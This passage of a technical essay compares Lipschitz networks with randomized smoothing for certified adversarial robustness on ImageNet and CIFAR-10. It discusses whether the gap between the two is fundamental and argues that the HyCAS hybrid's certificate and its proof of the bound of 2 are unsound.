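The difference in computation remains large. Even 1,200 samples per image are too many for software that must react to a camera in real time, and a diffusion denoiser adds computation to every sample. A single pass through a large Lipschitz network also takes substantial computation. The billion-weight LipNeXt does about 29 times as many multiplications per image as LiResNet, so at a fixed radius it uses tens of times less computation than a smoothed small network on easy images, not 100,000 times less. Smoothing is the better choice where accuracy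 matters most and each decision can wait. For a high volume of decisions, or for a guarantee that doesn't depend on random numbers, only a Lipschitz network is suitable.

### Is the gap fundamental?

Hu, Leino and colleagues acknowledge a noticeable gap between deterministic certification and randomized smoothing, but say nobody has shown that it comes from a fundamental limit of the deterministic approach. Their CIFAR-10 result supports this, since at a radius of 1 their network came within 0.4 points of the diffusion method and within 4.7 points of the best.

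The scores σ · Φ⁻¹(p_i) of a smoothed classifier have a known Lipschitz bound, so the smoothed classifier is itself a Lipschitz function. Since smoothed classifiers certify more than a third of ImageNet at a radius of 1, the Lipschitz condition does not rule out this accuracy. It is still unknown whether a network of practical size can represent such a function with layers whose Lipschitz bounds multiply to a tight overall bound, and whether training can find it.

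The gap may last because Lipschitz networks are more restricted in the layers they can use. A smoothed classifier can use attention, normalization and any depth, because averaging over noise supplies the bound afterwards, whereas a Lipschitz network needs a tight bound on every layer. It also has to produce in one pass what smoothing computes as an average over many. Published scaling results also suggest that the gap will be hard to close. At LipNeXt's latest rate of 1.3 points per doubling of its weights, closing a gap of 14.4 points would take about eleven more doublings, to over four trillion weights.

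Extrapolating from size alone is probably too pessimistic, because LipNeXt could also be trained on generated or outside images. But generated images improved smaller Lipschitz networks by only about three points, so most of the remaining improvement in deterministic methods would have to come from elsewhere.

The number of classes may also contribute to the gap on ImageNet, because LiResNet lost far more accuracy than an ordinary network as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,000. A smoothed classifier is an ordinary network with noisy inputs, so it may lose less accuracy than LiResNet as classes are added. This would explain why the two approaches are close on CIFAR-10 and far apart on ImageNet, but confirming it would require smoothing runs on the same subsets of classes.

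A more direct test would be to train a Lipschitz network to reproduce the scores of a smoothed classifier. If a large enough network could match them, the gap would come from training on labels alone. The layers would be the cause if the network could not match the scores even on its training images. None of the Lipschitz papers discussed here reports this experiment.

### What a hybrid guarantees

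Some methods combine the two approaches. HyCAS, proposed by Dhar and colleagues, replaces every convolution with three parallel streams of layers with limited norms and uses random masks to rescale the features inside the network. It also adds Gaussian noise to the image. At test time it computes two certificates. The first is the ordinary smoothing certificate for the vote, which holds with a stated probability. For the second, it freezes the random masks and divides the margin of the resulting fixed network by 4, on the grounds that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 2. HyCAS returns the label and radius of the larger certificate.

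HyCAS certifies the frozen network and the vote separately, but its choice between them has no certificate. Suppose the frozen network predicts "cat" with a radius of 1 and the vote gives "dog" with a radius of 0.8. HyCAS returns "cat", the label with the larger radius, and certifies a radius of 1. As the image moves, the cat radius can shrink by about 0.7 times the distance and the dog radius can grow by the full distance, so the answer can change to "dog" after a move of only 0.12. If both classifiers give the same label, the answer cannot change within the average of the two radii, but it can change before the larger one. A sound hybrid would certify that average when the labels agree and half the difference between the radii when they do not.

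The proof of the bound of 2 also has a gap. Each block mixes the three streams channel by channel, with weights that add up to 1 in every channel. The proof bounds the change in each channel separately and takes the largest, but ℓ2 distance combines the changes in all channels. For example, given a two-channel input (t, 0), one stream could return it unchanged and another could swap the channels to give (0, t). A mixture that takes the first channel from the first stream and the second channel from the other outputs (t, t), which is √2 times as long as the input, although neither stream increases the length. With three streams, the factor can reach √3 in every block. HyCAS rescales its last layer by the product of the block bounds, so if those bounds are too low, every certificate from the frozen network is too large.

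With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, the vote cannot certify any radius above 0.95, so the 40.7% that HyCAS reports on ImageNet at a radius of 1 must come almost entirely from the frozen network's certificate. That would be nearly twice LipNeXt's 22.4%, but the proof of the deterministic bound behind it does not hold as written.
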